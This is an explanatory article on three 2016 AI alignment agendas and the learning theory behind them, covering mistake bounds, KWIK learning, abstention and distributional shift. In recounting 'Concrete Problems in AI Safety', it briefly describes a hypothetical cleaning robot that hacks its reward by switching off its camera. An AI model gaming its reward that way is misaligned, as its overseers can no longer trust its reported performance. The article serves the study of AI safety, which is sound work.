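# Learning guarantees and experiments in the AI alignment agendas of 2016

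## Three research agendas and the learning theory behind them

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act as their operators intend. Much of the early work made no assumptions about how such systems would be built. Three research agendas from 2015 and 2016 focused on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples or rewards instead of following rules written by a programmer. They were set out in a series of essays by Paul Christiano, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. All three raised concerns about systems that learn from limited data and then have to act in cases the data did not cover. They differed on what would justify trusting such a system.

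### Authors and chronology

Christiano wrote the essays discussed here from April 2015 onwards, while he was a doctoral student at UC Berkeley. He finished his PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). He described the essays in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. The blog's index lists some forty titles, many of them about imitation, reward design and human approval. Several concern what he called act-based agents, which serve their user's short-term preferences about each action and pursue no long-term goal. On 28 May 2016 he added *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), about outcomes so bad that they must not happen even once.

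MIRI already had an agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that when the stakes are very high, extensive testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working is not enough, and designers also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well. That agenda did not assume that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second programme that did assume this and would take up most of the time of half its research team for at least a year.

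*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came out on 21 June 2016, before MIRI had finished its report. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, and Christiano. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research. The paper therefore covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quicker route (a negative side effect), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its designers might be unable to check its work often enough (the problem of scalable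 oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration, which is learning by trial without causing irreparable harm). Or it might carry office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use).

MIRI announced its own report on 27 July 2016. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight research topics. Three of them keep a human close to the system's decisions:

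- inductive ambiguity identification, or noticing when the training data leave the right answer open;
- robust imitation of humans;
- informed oversight, in which the system helps its overseer to judge what it has done.

The other five concern systems that act with less supervision, and include ways to limit a system's impact on the world and how strongly it optimizes for its goal.

The three agendas overlapped in both people and topics. Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and also supplied MIRI with ideas. Taylor and colleagues credit conversations with him for some of their topics, and in May MIRI had thanked him and Eliezer Yudkowsky for seeding many of the research directions, and Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussion. MIRI's July announcement, *New paper*, presented the first three of its eight topics as problems about act-based agents, which is Christiano's term. It also matched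 MIRI's topics with those in "Concrete Problems". Ambiguity identification roughly corresponds to robustness under distributional shift, informed oversight to scalable oversight, and impact measures to the avoidance of side effects. Safe exploration has no counterpart among MIRI's eight topics, and human imitation has none among the five in "Concrete Problems".

The subject matter overlaps heavily. According to MIRI, part of the disagreement is over where to start. The "Concrete Problems" group began with the long-term problems that apply most directly to present systems, because those are the easiest to connect to existing research, while Taylor and colleagues preferred broader and less explored topics. The rest of the disagreement is about guarantees, and understanding it requires some learning theory.

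### Hypotheses and batches of data

Learning theory is the mathematics of how well a learning procedure will do under stated assumptions about its data. Suppose, for example, that a controller operates a safety valve on a tank. The valve must close whenever the pressure reaches a certain mark on a gauge and stay open below it. The gauge has 1,024 marks, and the controller is not given the correct one.

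The controller's hypothesis class is the set of candidate rules it chooses from. Here the class contains 1,024 rules, one for each mark, all of the form "close at this mark or above". Realizability is the assumption that the true rule is in the class. It would fail if the right moment to close also depended on the temperature, since none of the 1,024 rules takes temperature into account. The assumption is harmless for a toy valve but very strong for a system that has to model the world. In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Jessica Taylor, the first author of the MIRI report, explained that this is because hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, and the universe is too large to fit.

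In batch learning, engineers collect a set of readings together with the correct action for each, pick a rule that fits them all, and install it without changing it afterwards. The usual guarantee assumes i.i.d. data, meaning that every reading, in training and afterwards, comes independently from one unchanging distribution. A rule that is wrong on more than 1 percent of readings has a chance of less than 0.99 to the power *m* of agreeing with *m* independent examples. There are fewer than 1,024 such rules, so with 1,150 examples, the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below 1 percent. The engineers can therefore be 99 percent confident that a rule that fits will have an error rate of at most 1 percent on future readings.

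All of this depends on future readings resembling the old ones. Suppose every training reading fell below mark 300 and the correct action was always to leave the valve open. Every rule with a mark of 300 or higher fits those data perfectly. When the tank later reaches mark 700, the controller faces an inductive ambiguity, a case whose correct label the training data leave undetermined. The 1 percent figure does not help, because it applies only to readings like the old ones. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano judged the batch guarantee more or less impossible to use rigorously in realistic settings, because data that arrive after training will normally follow a different distribution.

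### The halving algorithm

Online learning drops the assumption about where the data come from. The controller sees one reading at a time, acts, learns what the right action was, and updates before the next reading. An adversary may choose the readings to make it fail. Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in *Online Learning* that the learner cannot succeed without some restriction, because the adversary could declare every prediction wrong. Their first restriction, realizability, requires the correct answers to all agree with one fixed rule in the class, though the learner does not know which one.

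The controller can then keep a list of the rules that have made no error so far, starting with all 1,024. Following an arbitrary rule from the list can lead to many errors. If the controller always follows the rule with the lowest remaining mark, and the true mark is 1,024, an adversary can send readings of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each time, the controller wrongly closes the valve and eliminates only one rule, so it makes 1,023 errors before only the true rule is left.

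The halving algorithm takes a majority vote instead:

1. A reading arrives, and every rule on the list gives its prediction.
2. The controller takes the action that most of the rules predict.
3. It learns the correct action and strikes out every rule that predicted the other one.

If the first reading is 600, the rules with marks from 1 to 600 predict "close" and the remaining 424 predict "open", so the controller closes the valve. The algorithm then discards the 424 rules if closing was right, or the 600 if it was wrong. The controller is wrong only when at least half of the remaining rules predict incorrectly, so every error removes at least half of them.

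Each error removes at least half of the remaining rules, so a list of 1,024 shrinks to at most 512 after one error, 256 after two, and one after ten. The true rule is never wrong, so it stays on the list. An eleventh error is impossible because it would leave less than one rule. In general, if the class has |*H*| members and the controller has made *M* errors, the list holds at least one rule and at most |*H*|/2^*M*, so *M* is at most log₂|*H*|.

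This is a mistake bound, a limit on the total number of errors. It is strong given how little it assumes about the data. The readings can come in any order, from any source, for any length of time. Doubling the number of rules raises the limit by one.

The bound gives no information about when the errors occur. Suppose only two rules remain on the list, with marks 700 and 701, and they disagree only about a reading of exactly 700. The tank may run for ten years without that reading, and the controller will make no errors in that time, but the last error is still to come. The bound also counts all errors equally. Closing the valve too early may waste an hour's production, while leaving it open too long may destroy the tank, so a total of ten errors could mean ten destroyed tanks.

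Active learning, in which the system chooses which examples a human labels, can settle such doubts early. The valve controller could ask an engineer what to do at mark 512, and either answer would eliminate half the rules. Ten such questions would identify the true mark before the valve goes into service. This requires an engineer who can answer questions about pressures the tank has never reached. The controller could instead wait and ask only when the remaining rules disagree about a reading. This is roughly the idea of KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, which MIRI built on.

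The mistake bound also depends on the list being finite. If the gauge is continuous, the true threshold can be any number between 0 and 1. This class is still easy to learn in batch from i.i.d. data, but Sutherland and Hu show that in online learning an adversary can force an error in every round, forever. The adversary sends a reading halfway between the highest value known to mean "open" and the lowest known to mean "close", then declares the controller's choice wrong. Some threshold always agrees with all the answers given so far, so realizability holds even though there is no mistake bound.

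### Regret and weighted hypotheses

Halving is also brittle. If the true rule is not in the class, or if one correct answer is reported incorrectly, the algorithm may remove its best rule and never restore it. The weighted majority algorithm avoids this by reducing a rule's weight when it errs instead of removing it. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, the controller follows the weighted vote, and each wrong rule loses half its weight.

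The proof resembles the earlier one. Whenever the controller errs, rules holding at least half of the total weight were wrong, and halving their weights cuts the total by at least a quarter. For a class of *n* rules, the total after *M* errors is therefore at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. It is also at least (1/2)^*k*, the weight of the best rule after *k* errors. Solving for *M* shows that the controller makes at most 2.4(*k* + log₂ *n*) errors, the limit given in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin. If the best of the 1,024 valve rules errs 20 times, the controller errs at most about 72 times.

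Regret is the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best rule in a comparison class. Here the bound limits regret to about 52 errors. If every rule in the class performs badly, the learner may perform badly too and still meet the bound.

How small the regret can be depends on what the learner gets to see. In the valve example, one correct answer shows how all 1,024 rules would have done, and Christiano noted that regret then grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. When a learner sees only how its own choice turned out, regret typically grows in proportion to the size of the class. For example, a person trying 1,024 combinations on a lock rules out only one with each failure, and the right one may come last. Pure prediction resembles the valve example, while reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its own actions bring, often resembles the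 lock.

Weights can also be read as degrees of belief. In a Bayesian mixture, each hypothesis assigns a probability to the next outcome, and its weight is how credible it is. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observed outcome, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. If two hypotheses start with equal weights and assign the observed outcome probabilities of 90 and 50 percent, their weights become about 64 and 36 percent. Halving's eliminations are the extreme case, where a hypothesis assigned the outcome zero probability and its weight drops to zero.

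A mixture also has a guarantee. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture gives any sequence of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability assigned to what happened), the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂ 1,024, which is again 10. The guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture must give the true hypothesis at least some fixed share of its weight. In MIRI's version of the talk, Taylor wrote this condition as *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every possible rule *f*, where *Q* is the system's prior belief, *P* the unknown correct one, and *k* a constant. The condition is weaker than knowing the truth at the outset, but it excludes a learner that gave the truth no weight, because updating multiplies each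 weight and a weight of zero stays zero.

### What each group wanted to be able to claim

The three groups wanted different kinds of results, so the ten-error bound would have suited some better than others. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", arguing that one small mistake can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system. Halving does eventually stop making errors, but nobody can say in advance when. Christiano wanted to show that if people had an AI that predicted well, they could use it to build an AI that did some other task well. He preferred to define "predicted well" with a regret bound, although for catastrophes he needed something stricter than a bound on total regret. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". An experiment can support the claim that a certain method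 improved a certain system in the environments where someone tried it. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, but real systems may not meet them. Experiments need no such assumptions about the systems they measure, though it is uncertain how far their results apply beyond the cases tried.

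## MIRI's proposal for classifiers that ask when their training data are ambiguous

MIRI expected people to have AI systems learn human values, so it wanted systems that eventually make no significant mistakes. Taylor and colleagues thought nobody could write these values down as a formula, so a system would have to learn them from examples, and the examples would leave gaps. A human can fill a gap once someone has noticed it. The danger is that the system will miss the gap and act on whatever rule its training happened to produce. Taylor and colleagues called the task of spotting such gaps, and asking a human only when necessary, inductive ambiguity identification.

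In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor imagined a classifier trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs. The labels don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat, so even a classifier with superhuman accuracy on that data set could classify wild cats differently than a person would. If it could report the ambiguity instead, its operators could step in, and they would also learn what kind of training data was missing.

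### The tank classifier

Taylor and colleagues illustrated this with a well-known parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network does so well with so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

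The story is doubtful. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation of its origins, concludes that it probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 work by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, but the passage from it in *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post on the same question, calls the story a legend. In that version, the army photographs woods with and without tanks, and the tanks' nationality is not part of the story. Tom Dietterich also told Taylor and colleagues a similar story about a classifier in his own laboratory that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides to tell the bugs apart.

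The argument does not depend on whether the army really did this. Two rules fit the photographs perfectly, one based on the type of tank and one based on brightness, and no number of additional photographs of Soviet tanks on sunny days and American tanks on cloudy days would rule out either. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that the collection has no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user about one.

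### Why 95 percent was not enough

Several existing techniques partly addressed the problem. A Bayesian classifier stays uncertain about its parameters. If one parameter represents how much light levels matter, the classifier will be unsure about a bright picture of an American tank. Taylor and colleagues thought the hard part was giving it the right parameters. Neural networks were known to be overconfident and did not flag ambiguities by default.

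An active learner could eliminate the brightness rule at once by requesting a label for an American tank in sunshine. However, most work on active learning assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or i.i.d. examples from a distribution the learner could already access in training. In practice, according to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a learner that picks the most ambiguous questions may also end up asking people weird ones that teach it little.

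The i.i.d. assumption fits poorly when people react to a system. If the Soviets learn that the classifier is in use, they may repaint their tanks to look American, so using the classifier changes the data. Taylor and colleagues noted that spammers already respond to spam filters in this way.

Conformal prediction came closest to offering a formal guarantee. A conformal predictor gives a set of plausible labels rather than one, and under certain conditions the set contains the true label about 95 percent of the time. Ambiguous pictures should usually get more than one label. Taylor and colleagues objected that the method requires exchangeability (roughly, that the examples could equally well have arrived in any order), which is only slightly weaker than requiring i.i.d. data. They also objected to the 95 percent rate, which allows about 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, because they had in mind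 settings where even one error could be highly undesirable.

The figure is also an average over all cases. If bright American tanks make up 3 percent of the pictures, a predictor can mislabel every one of them and still meet its 95 percent target. The errors may therefore all fall on the ambiguous cases that worried MIRI.

### The KWIK protocol

MIRI found a precedent in reinforcement learning research for the guarantee it wanted. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must distinguish what their data establish from what they are guessing. In one example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three routes and tries to minimize the total cost. Each link has three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent does not know. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route and finds that a link with the numbers [1, 1,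 1] has a cost of 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] has a cost of 1.

An agent that simply fits weights to these data might settle on 1, 1 and 1. It would then estimate the top route's cost at 14 and the middle route's at 13, and always take the middle route, although the top route costs 12. A more careful agent works out which costs follow from the data. A link with [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0]. No combination of the observed links gives [0, 0, 1], so the agent does not know that link's cost. It tries the link and discovers the cheaper route.

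The KWIK framework models this as a game in which both sides know the hypothesis class *H*, a tolerance ε and a permitted probability of failure δ.

1. The environment picks a true model *h*\* from *H* and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks an input *x*. It may choose as an adversary would, taking the learner's past behaviour into account.
3. The learner gives an answer or says "I don't know".
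4. Any answer must lie within ε of the true value *h*\*(*x*). One answer outside that range means that the learner has lost the whole game, which may happen with probability at most δ.
5. If the learner said "I don't know", it sees a label for *x* and drops the hypotheses that the label rules out. Then the next input arrives.

The learner must also keep its total number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit, since otherwise it could succeed by giving that answer every time. In MIRI's use of the framework, a human provides the labels. The proof still holds if the tanks are repainted, because the inputs may depend on the learner's behaviour in any way, as long as one fixed rule still gives the correct labels.

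When the class is finite and the labels have no noise, the learner described by Li and colleagues answers if all the remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Its answers are never wrong, because the true hypothesis is always among those that agree. It outputs "I don't know" only when hypotheses disagree, so the label it then receives rules out at least one of them. This can therefore happen at most |*H*| − 1 times. If the class contains only the two rules about tank type and brightness, one question is enough.

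Li and colleagues also give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain patron is present, unless another is there to keep the peace. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways of assigning the two roles. An owner who knows the rule has this form needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

### 1,023 questions or ten errors

With 1,024 candidate marks, the valve controller asks at most 1,023 questions and makes no errors. It asks that many if the true mark is 1,024 and the pressure climbs one mark at a time. At a reading of 1, one rule predicts "close" and the other 1,023 predict "open". The controller asks an engineer, learns that "open" is right, and removes one rule. The same thing happens at each reading up to 1,023, after which only the true rule is left. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*,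 point out that the limit is tight for threshold rules like these, so no method can guarantee fewer questions without risking an error.

Majority vote makes at most one error on the same readings. It follows the large majority for "open" each time, so it can err only when two rules are left and the vote is tied. Its worst case is a series of readings that each split the remaining rules in half, with the controller wrong every time, which produces the ten errors of the halving bound. The KWIK controller would ask ten questions on that series.

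The strict learner thus asks the most questions when each answer is almost certain in advance, and an engineer who has replied "open" 900 times in a row may well have stopped reading the questions.

Sayedi and colleagues analyzed the case where the learner may make a few errors. With one error allowed and 1,024 rules, the controller can follow the majority whenever fewer than 32 rules give a different answer, and ask otherwise. Each question removes at least 32 rules, so the controller asks at most 32 questions before its first error. An error leaves fewer than 32 rules, which the controller can handle by the strict method, keeping the total below 64 questions. Adjusting the threshold as it goes reduces the total to about 45. The problem is equivalent to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.

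| Errors allowed | Limit on "I don't know" answers, 1,024 rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 3 | about 23 |
| 10 | 0 |

This is a remarkable bargain in most applications, but not in MIRI's, where the first error might be the catastrophic one.

Guaranteeing that a learner never errs takes especially many questions when exceptions are rare. Sayedi and colleagues consider a class of rules that each say "no" to every input except one. A learner that may err once can keep saying "no" until it is wrong, which reveals the exception, but a learner that may never err has to ask about every new input until it finds the exception. That can take more than a billion questions if the inputs are strings of 30 binary digits. A single dangerous case among many harmless ones has the same structure, so the guarantee requires the most questions in a situation where people would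 most want it.

### Noisy labels and linear models

People do not always label consistently, and the version of KWIK in Taylor's talk allows for this. The true model gives each input a probability, such as an 80 percent chance that a person would call the picture a cat, but a learner that asks sees only a single yes or no, so one label can no longer refute a hypothesis. Li and colleagues show that a learner can estimate one unknown probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, after saying "I don't know" (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) times. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,060 times for a single input, compared with once if the labels had no noise.

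With several noisy hypotheses, the learner compares their total squared errors in rounds where they disagree and discards the worse ones. For *k* fixed hypotheses, the limit is proportional to (*k*/ε²) ln(*k*/δ).

An infinite class can also be easy to learn if it has enough structure. For linear models with *d* variables and no noise, *d* admissions are enough. As in the network example, each new input is either a combination of earlier ones, so the learner can work out its value, or it adds a new direction, which can happen only *d* times. With noise, the limit rises to about *d*³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is on the order of ten million for ten variables and ε = 0.1.

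### Where the guarantee fails

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this work was far from what they needed. They knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear models. It was an open question what guarantees were possible for richer classes, such as neural networks.

KWIK also depends on realizability, and it can fail without warning when that assumption doesn't hold. Suppose the right moment to close the valve also depends on the temperature, which the rules ignore. The controller may ask questions until only one rule is left. No other rule can then disagree with it, so the controller never asks again and never sees the labels that would expose the mistake. Li and colleagues require only that the limit on questions still hold in such cases, and they list the case of a true rule outside the class as an open problem.

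MIRI hoped for a learner that would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses could model well, and flag its own predictions as doubtful. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, had already relaxed the realizability assumption by allowing every hypothesis to be somewhat wrong. They found that this could make learning substantially slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues considered the limitation severe, because even with a linear hypothesis class the user may have to provide a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions *d*, compared with just *d* labels in the realizable case without noise.

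### Unanimous prediction

While MIRI was writing its report, Khani, Rinard and Liang, a group at Stanford and MIT, built a working system on the same principle, described in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016). Their program turns English questions into database queries, and is meant to either get the query right or say "don't know". They assumed that each word contributes a fixed set of symbols to the query. The program considers every mapping from words to symbols that fits the training examples, and answers only if all these mappings give the same result.

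Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The program can then answer "area of Ohio" by taking the query for "cities in Ohio", subtracting the one for "cities in Iowa" and adding the one for "area of Iowa". It does not have to identify which word produced which symbol. The network example used the same reasoning to derive the cost of a new link from the costs of old ones.

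Khani and colleagues proved that the program can tell whether all the consistent mappings agree about a question by comparing just two of them, even though there may be infinitely many. They let the mappings take fractional values, so that the consistent ones form a convex region. The program picks one mapping from the interior of this region and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If the consistent mappings disagree about a question, those that agree with the first mapping form a slice of the region with zero volume, so with probability one the second mapping will disagree with the first.

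The result holds for any choice of training and test questions, so an adversary who picks them can make the program abstain more often but cannot make it err. Khani and colleagues extended the result to an adversary who corrupts a limited number of training labels. The program then has to consider a wider set of mappings and abstains more often. Unlike KWIK, the method does not limit how often the program may say "don't know".

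They tested it on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. The program produced complete queries for 59 percent of the test questions, all of them correct. The best existing system had 91.1 percent precision and recall, so it answered far more questions but got about one answer in eleven wrong. Khani and colleagues suggested using their method as a first filter in critical applications, with humans handling the rest, which is close to what MIRI had in mind.

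The proof did not cover the GeoQuery test, because real questions violated the assumption about fixed symbols. The perfect score is therefore an experimental finding. The system gave about 165 complete answers without an error, but a system with a true error rate of nearly 2 percent could have done the same by chance.

### Taylor's Bayesian version

In August 2016, Taylor presented her own approach in slides published by MIRI. It uses two priors, the system's prior *Q* and the unknown correct prior *P*, rather than starting from a list of competing hypotheses. Both are priors over complete mappings *f*, each of which gives a yes or no for every possible input. The system is meant to do a classification task almost as well, on average over *P*, as if it had known *P*. This is hopeless if *Q* and *P* can differ in any way, so Taylor added the grain-of-truth assumption, *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*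 for every *f*.

*Q* is then a mixture in which *P* has a share of 1/*k*, so *P* gives any event at most *k* times the probability that *Q* gives it. Suppose *k* is 1,000, and the designers choose a policy for which the chance of any catastrophe during the whole run is one in a million under *Q*. Under *P*, the chance is then at most one in a thousand. The designers can calculate this bound without knowing *P* if they know *k*. *Q* may greatly overestimate a danger, in which case the system asks some needless questions, but it cannot underestimate the danger by more than a factor of *k*. A further argument is needed to show that a system this cautious can ask few enough questions to be useful.

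This has two advantages over KWIK. The guarantee depends on *P*'s share of the mixture, not on the number of hypotheses, so *Q* can cover infinitely many mappings while *k* stays moderate. *P* also only has to be a good state of belief, which may be uncertain about the true mapping, and this partly answers Taylor's complaint that the universe is too big to fit inside a learner. But the designers still have to find a *Q* that contains *P*, and they have no direct way of checking that it does. Taylor and colleagues added that reasoning with a full joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions would be intractable, so any practical system would need good approximations.

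In the version of the talk that MIRI published, Taylor said that initial results for the approach suggested a system could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, such as online supervised learning. She added, "We haven't completed this research avenue". The post has no theorem for the general problem, and refers readers to separate notes on catastrophes by Christiano, Ryan Carey and Taylor.

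### Later theory of abstention

Learning theorists were meanwhile studying abstention for their own reasons. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes KWIK as a strict restriction of the mistake-bound model. Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner by guessing whenever it would have said "I don't know", but KWIK learning can be exponentially harder than mistake-bound learning, as it is for the class of rules with a single exception.

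Li and colleagues had asked whether some measure of a class's "dimension" would determine how many admissions of ignorance it requires. In ordinary online learning, the corresponding measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of errors an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the true rule is in the class. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) adapts this idea to learners that may abstain as well as err. It improves on Sayedi and colleagues' work with an optimal algorithm for trading off errors against abstentions, which applies to infinite classes as well as small finite ones. The algorithm requires the true rule to be in the class, but the paper also gives upper and lower bounds on the number of abstentions needed when it is not.

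*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) also allows the true rule to lie outside the class. It assigns a loss to each error and each abstention, and its guarantees bound regret. If the learner saw the correct label in every round, KWIK would be the special case in which errors have infinite loss and abstentions have finite loss. But a regret bound is useful only if errors have finite loss, since a single infinite loss would make the total infinite.

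With finite costs, a learner can satisfy a regret bound and still keep making errors indefinitely. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* cites an earlier result for learners that cannot abstain and whose class of rules may not contain the true one. Under that result, a learner makes at most as many errors as the best rule in the class, plus a term that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Because this limit keeps growing, it cannot establish that the errors ever stop, as MIRI's "zero significant mistakes" would require.

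## Distributional shift and safe exploration in Concrete Problems in AI Safety

While MIRI began with a guarantee and looked for a learner that could meet it, Amodei and colleagues began with failures they had already seen. Some members of the group had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and found that the systems transcribed noisy speech very badly, often with high confidence. In an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei traced his interest in AI safety to this kind of brittleness, which he had noticed while working at Baidu and Google.

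### Why start with present systems

Amodei's main argument was about how research makes progress. He thought science had gained a great deal from an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects that a system has some flaw, tests it, finds only part of the flaw, and tries again. Researchers who disagree about a speech recognizer, for example, can play it a noisy recording. They can't test a superintelligent machine, because none exists, so they can argue indefinitely about what one would do with a badly specified goal.

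Amodei and colleagues left extreme scenarios aside. They wrote that a productive discussion of accidents does not require them and that they can lead to needless, imprecise speculation, as some critics had complained. But Amodei told Seth Baum in an interview that the world might face such scenarios eventually and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. He called his difference with long-term safety researchers "more tactical".

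The tactic works only if the problems of present systems carry over to later ones. Amodei thought they would, because he saw the scenarios that worried people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the same five problems in a machine more powerful than humans. He presented this as a hope. It is the weakest part of the argument, since a failure that appears only in very capable systems cannot turn up in tests on weaker ones. The approach won over people whom the extreme scenarios had put off. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticized concern about long-term risks, welcomed the paper. Amodei attributed doubts like Etzioni's to vagueness about how anyone would work on such risks.

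In two of the five problems, the designers have given the system the right objective, but it has not learned enough to pursue that objective safely. The imaginary cleaning robot might learn on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well and then use them in an office. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap, having never seen a pet before. Both are failures of robustness to distributional shift. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing accidents while the robot is still learning how to use its tools, such as when it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

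### Two distributions and two aims

In the formal version of distributional shift, engineers train a model on one distribution, *p*₀, for which they have plenty of labelled examples, and deploy it on another, *p*\*, for which they have few or none. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to often perform well on *p*\*, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or request human input.

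An error can do more damage if nobody notices it. A classifier may give a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor looks at the case. A program managing a power grid may wrongly predict with high confidence that one region is short of electricity, and overload the grid. Safety checks that depend on a trained model can fail in the same way, for example when a robot uses its vision system to confirm that a route is clear.

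The second aim is close to MIRI's inductive ambiguity identification, but performing well "often" is a much weaker requirement than making no significant mistakes. The set-up is also simpler than the KWIK game, in which an adversary reacts to the learner, because *p*\* is one fixed distribution. Amodei and colleagues knew of online versions in which the data keep changing, but chose two fixed distributions for simplicity.

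### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The most common assumption about the two distributions is covariate shift, which means that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is an input and *y* the correct output. Some inputs may become more common and others rarer, but the correct output for each input stays the same.

Suppose that 90 percent of the floors in the robot's training data are tile and 10 percent are carpet. Suppose also that the robot chooses the wrong cleaning method for 1 percent of tile floors and 20 percent of carpets. Its error rate is then 2.9 percent on the training distribution and 10.5 percent in a building where half the floors are carpet.

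With importance weighting, the engineers can predict the second figure from a count of the new building's carpet and tile floors, without any labels. They multiply each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which is how common that input is in the new building divided by how common it is in the training data. A carpet gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a tile floor 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the weighted error rate is 10.5 percent. They can also retrain the robot on the weighted examples, which makes errors on carpet count more.

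The estimate becomes unreliable when the new inputs were rare in training. If the training data contained no carpets, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. If they contained very few, those few would determine the result, and a slightly different sample would give a very different answer. Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of the estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless *p*₀ and *p*\* are close.

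In a standard example of how fast the variance grows, the training inputs follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the deployed inputs follow the same curve with its mean moved to *m*. The weight of an example at *x* is then exp(*mx* − *m*²/2), and its square is exp(2*mx* − *m*²). Over the training distribution, exp(2*mx*) averages exp(2*m*²), so the mean squared weight is exp(2*m*² − *m*²) = exp(*m*²). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for any two Gaussians, of which this result is a special case. The weights always average 1, so their variance is exp(*m*²) − 1.

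Statisticians often express the loss as an effective sample size. As *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains, if the effective sample size is half the actual number of examples, the weighted estimate is about as good as an ordinary estimate from half as many examples. Dividing the number of examples by the mean squared weight gives a good approximation of the effective sample size.

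| Distance *m* between the means | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | about 7,800 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | about 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | about 1 |

At *m* = 3, half of the deployed inputs lie above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training inputs do. An example at 0 has a weight of 0.01, while one at 4 has a weight of about 1,800. A sample of 10,000 has roughly a one in four chance of containing an example above 4, and the estimate depends heavily on whether it does.

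Small shifts in many features can have the same effect as a large shift in one. If an input has 100 independent features and each one moves by only 0.3 standard deviations, the exponent is 100 × 0.09 = 9, and the mean squared weight is again about 8,100. The mean squared weight becomes infinite if the deployed inputs have at least twice the variance of the training inputs, even when the two means are equal.

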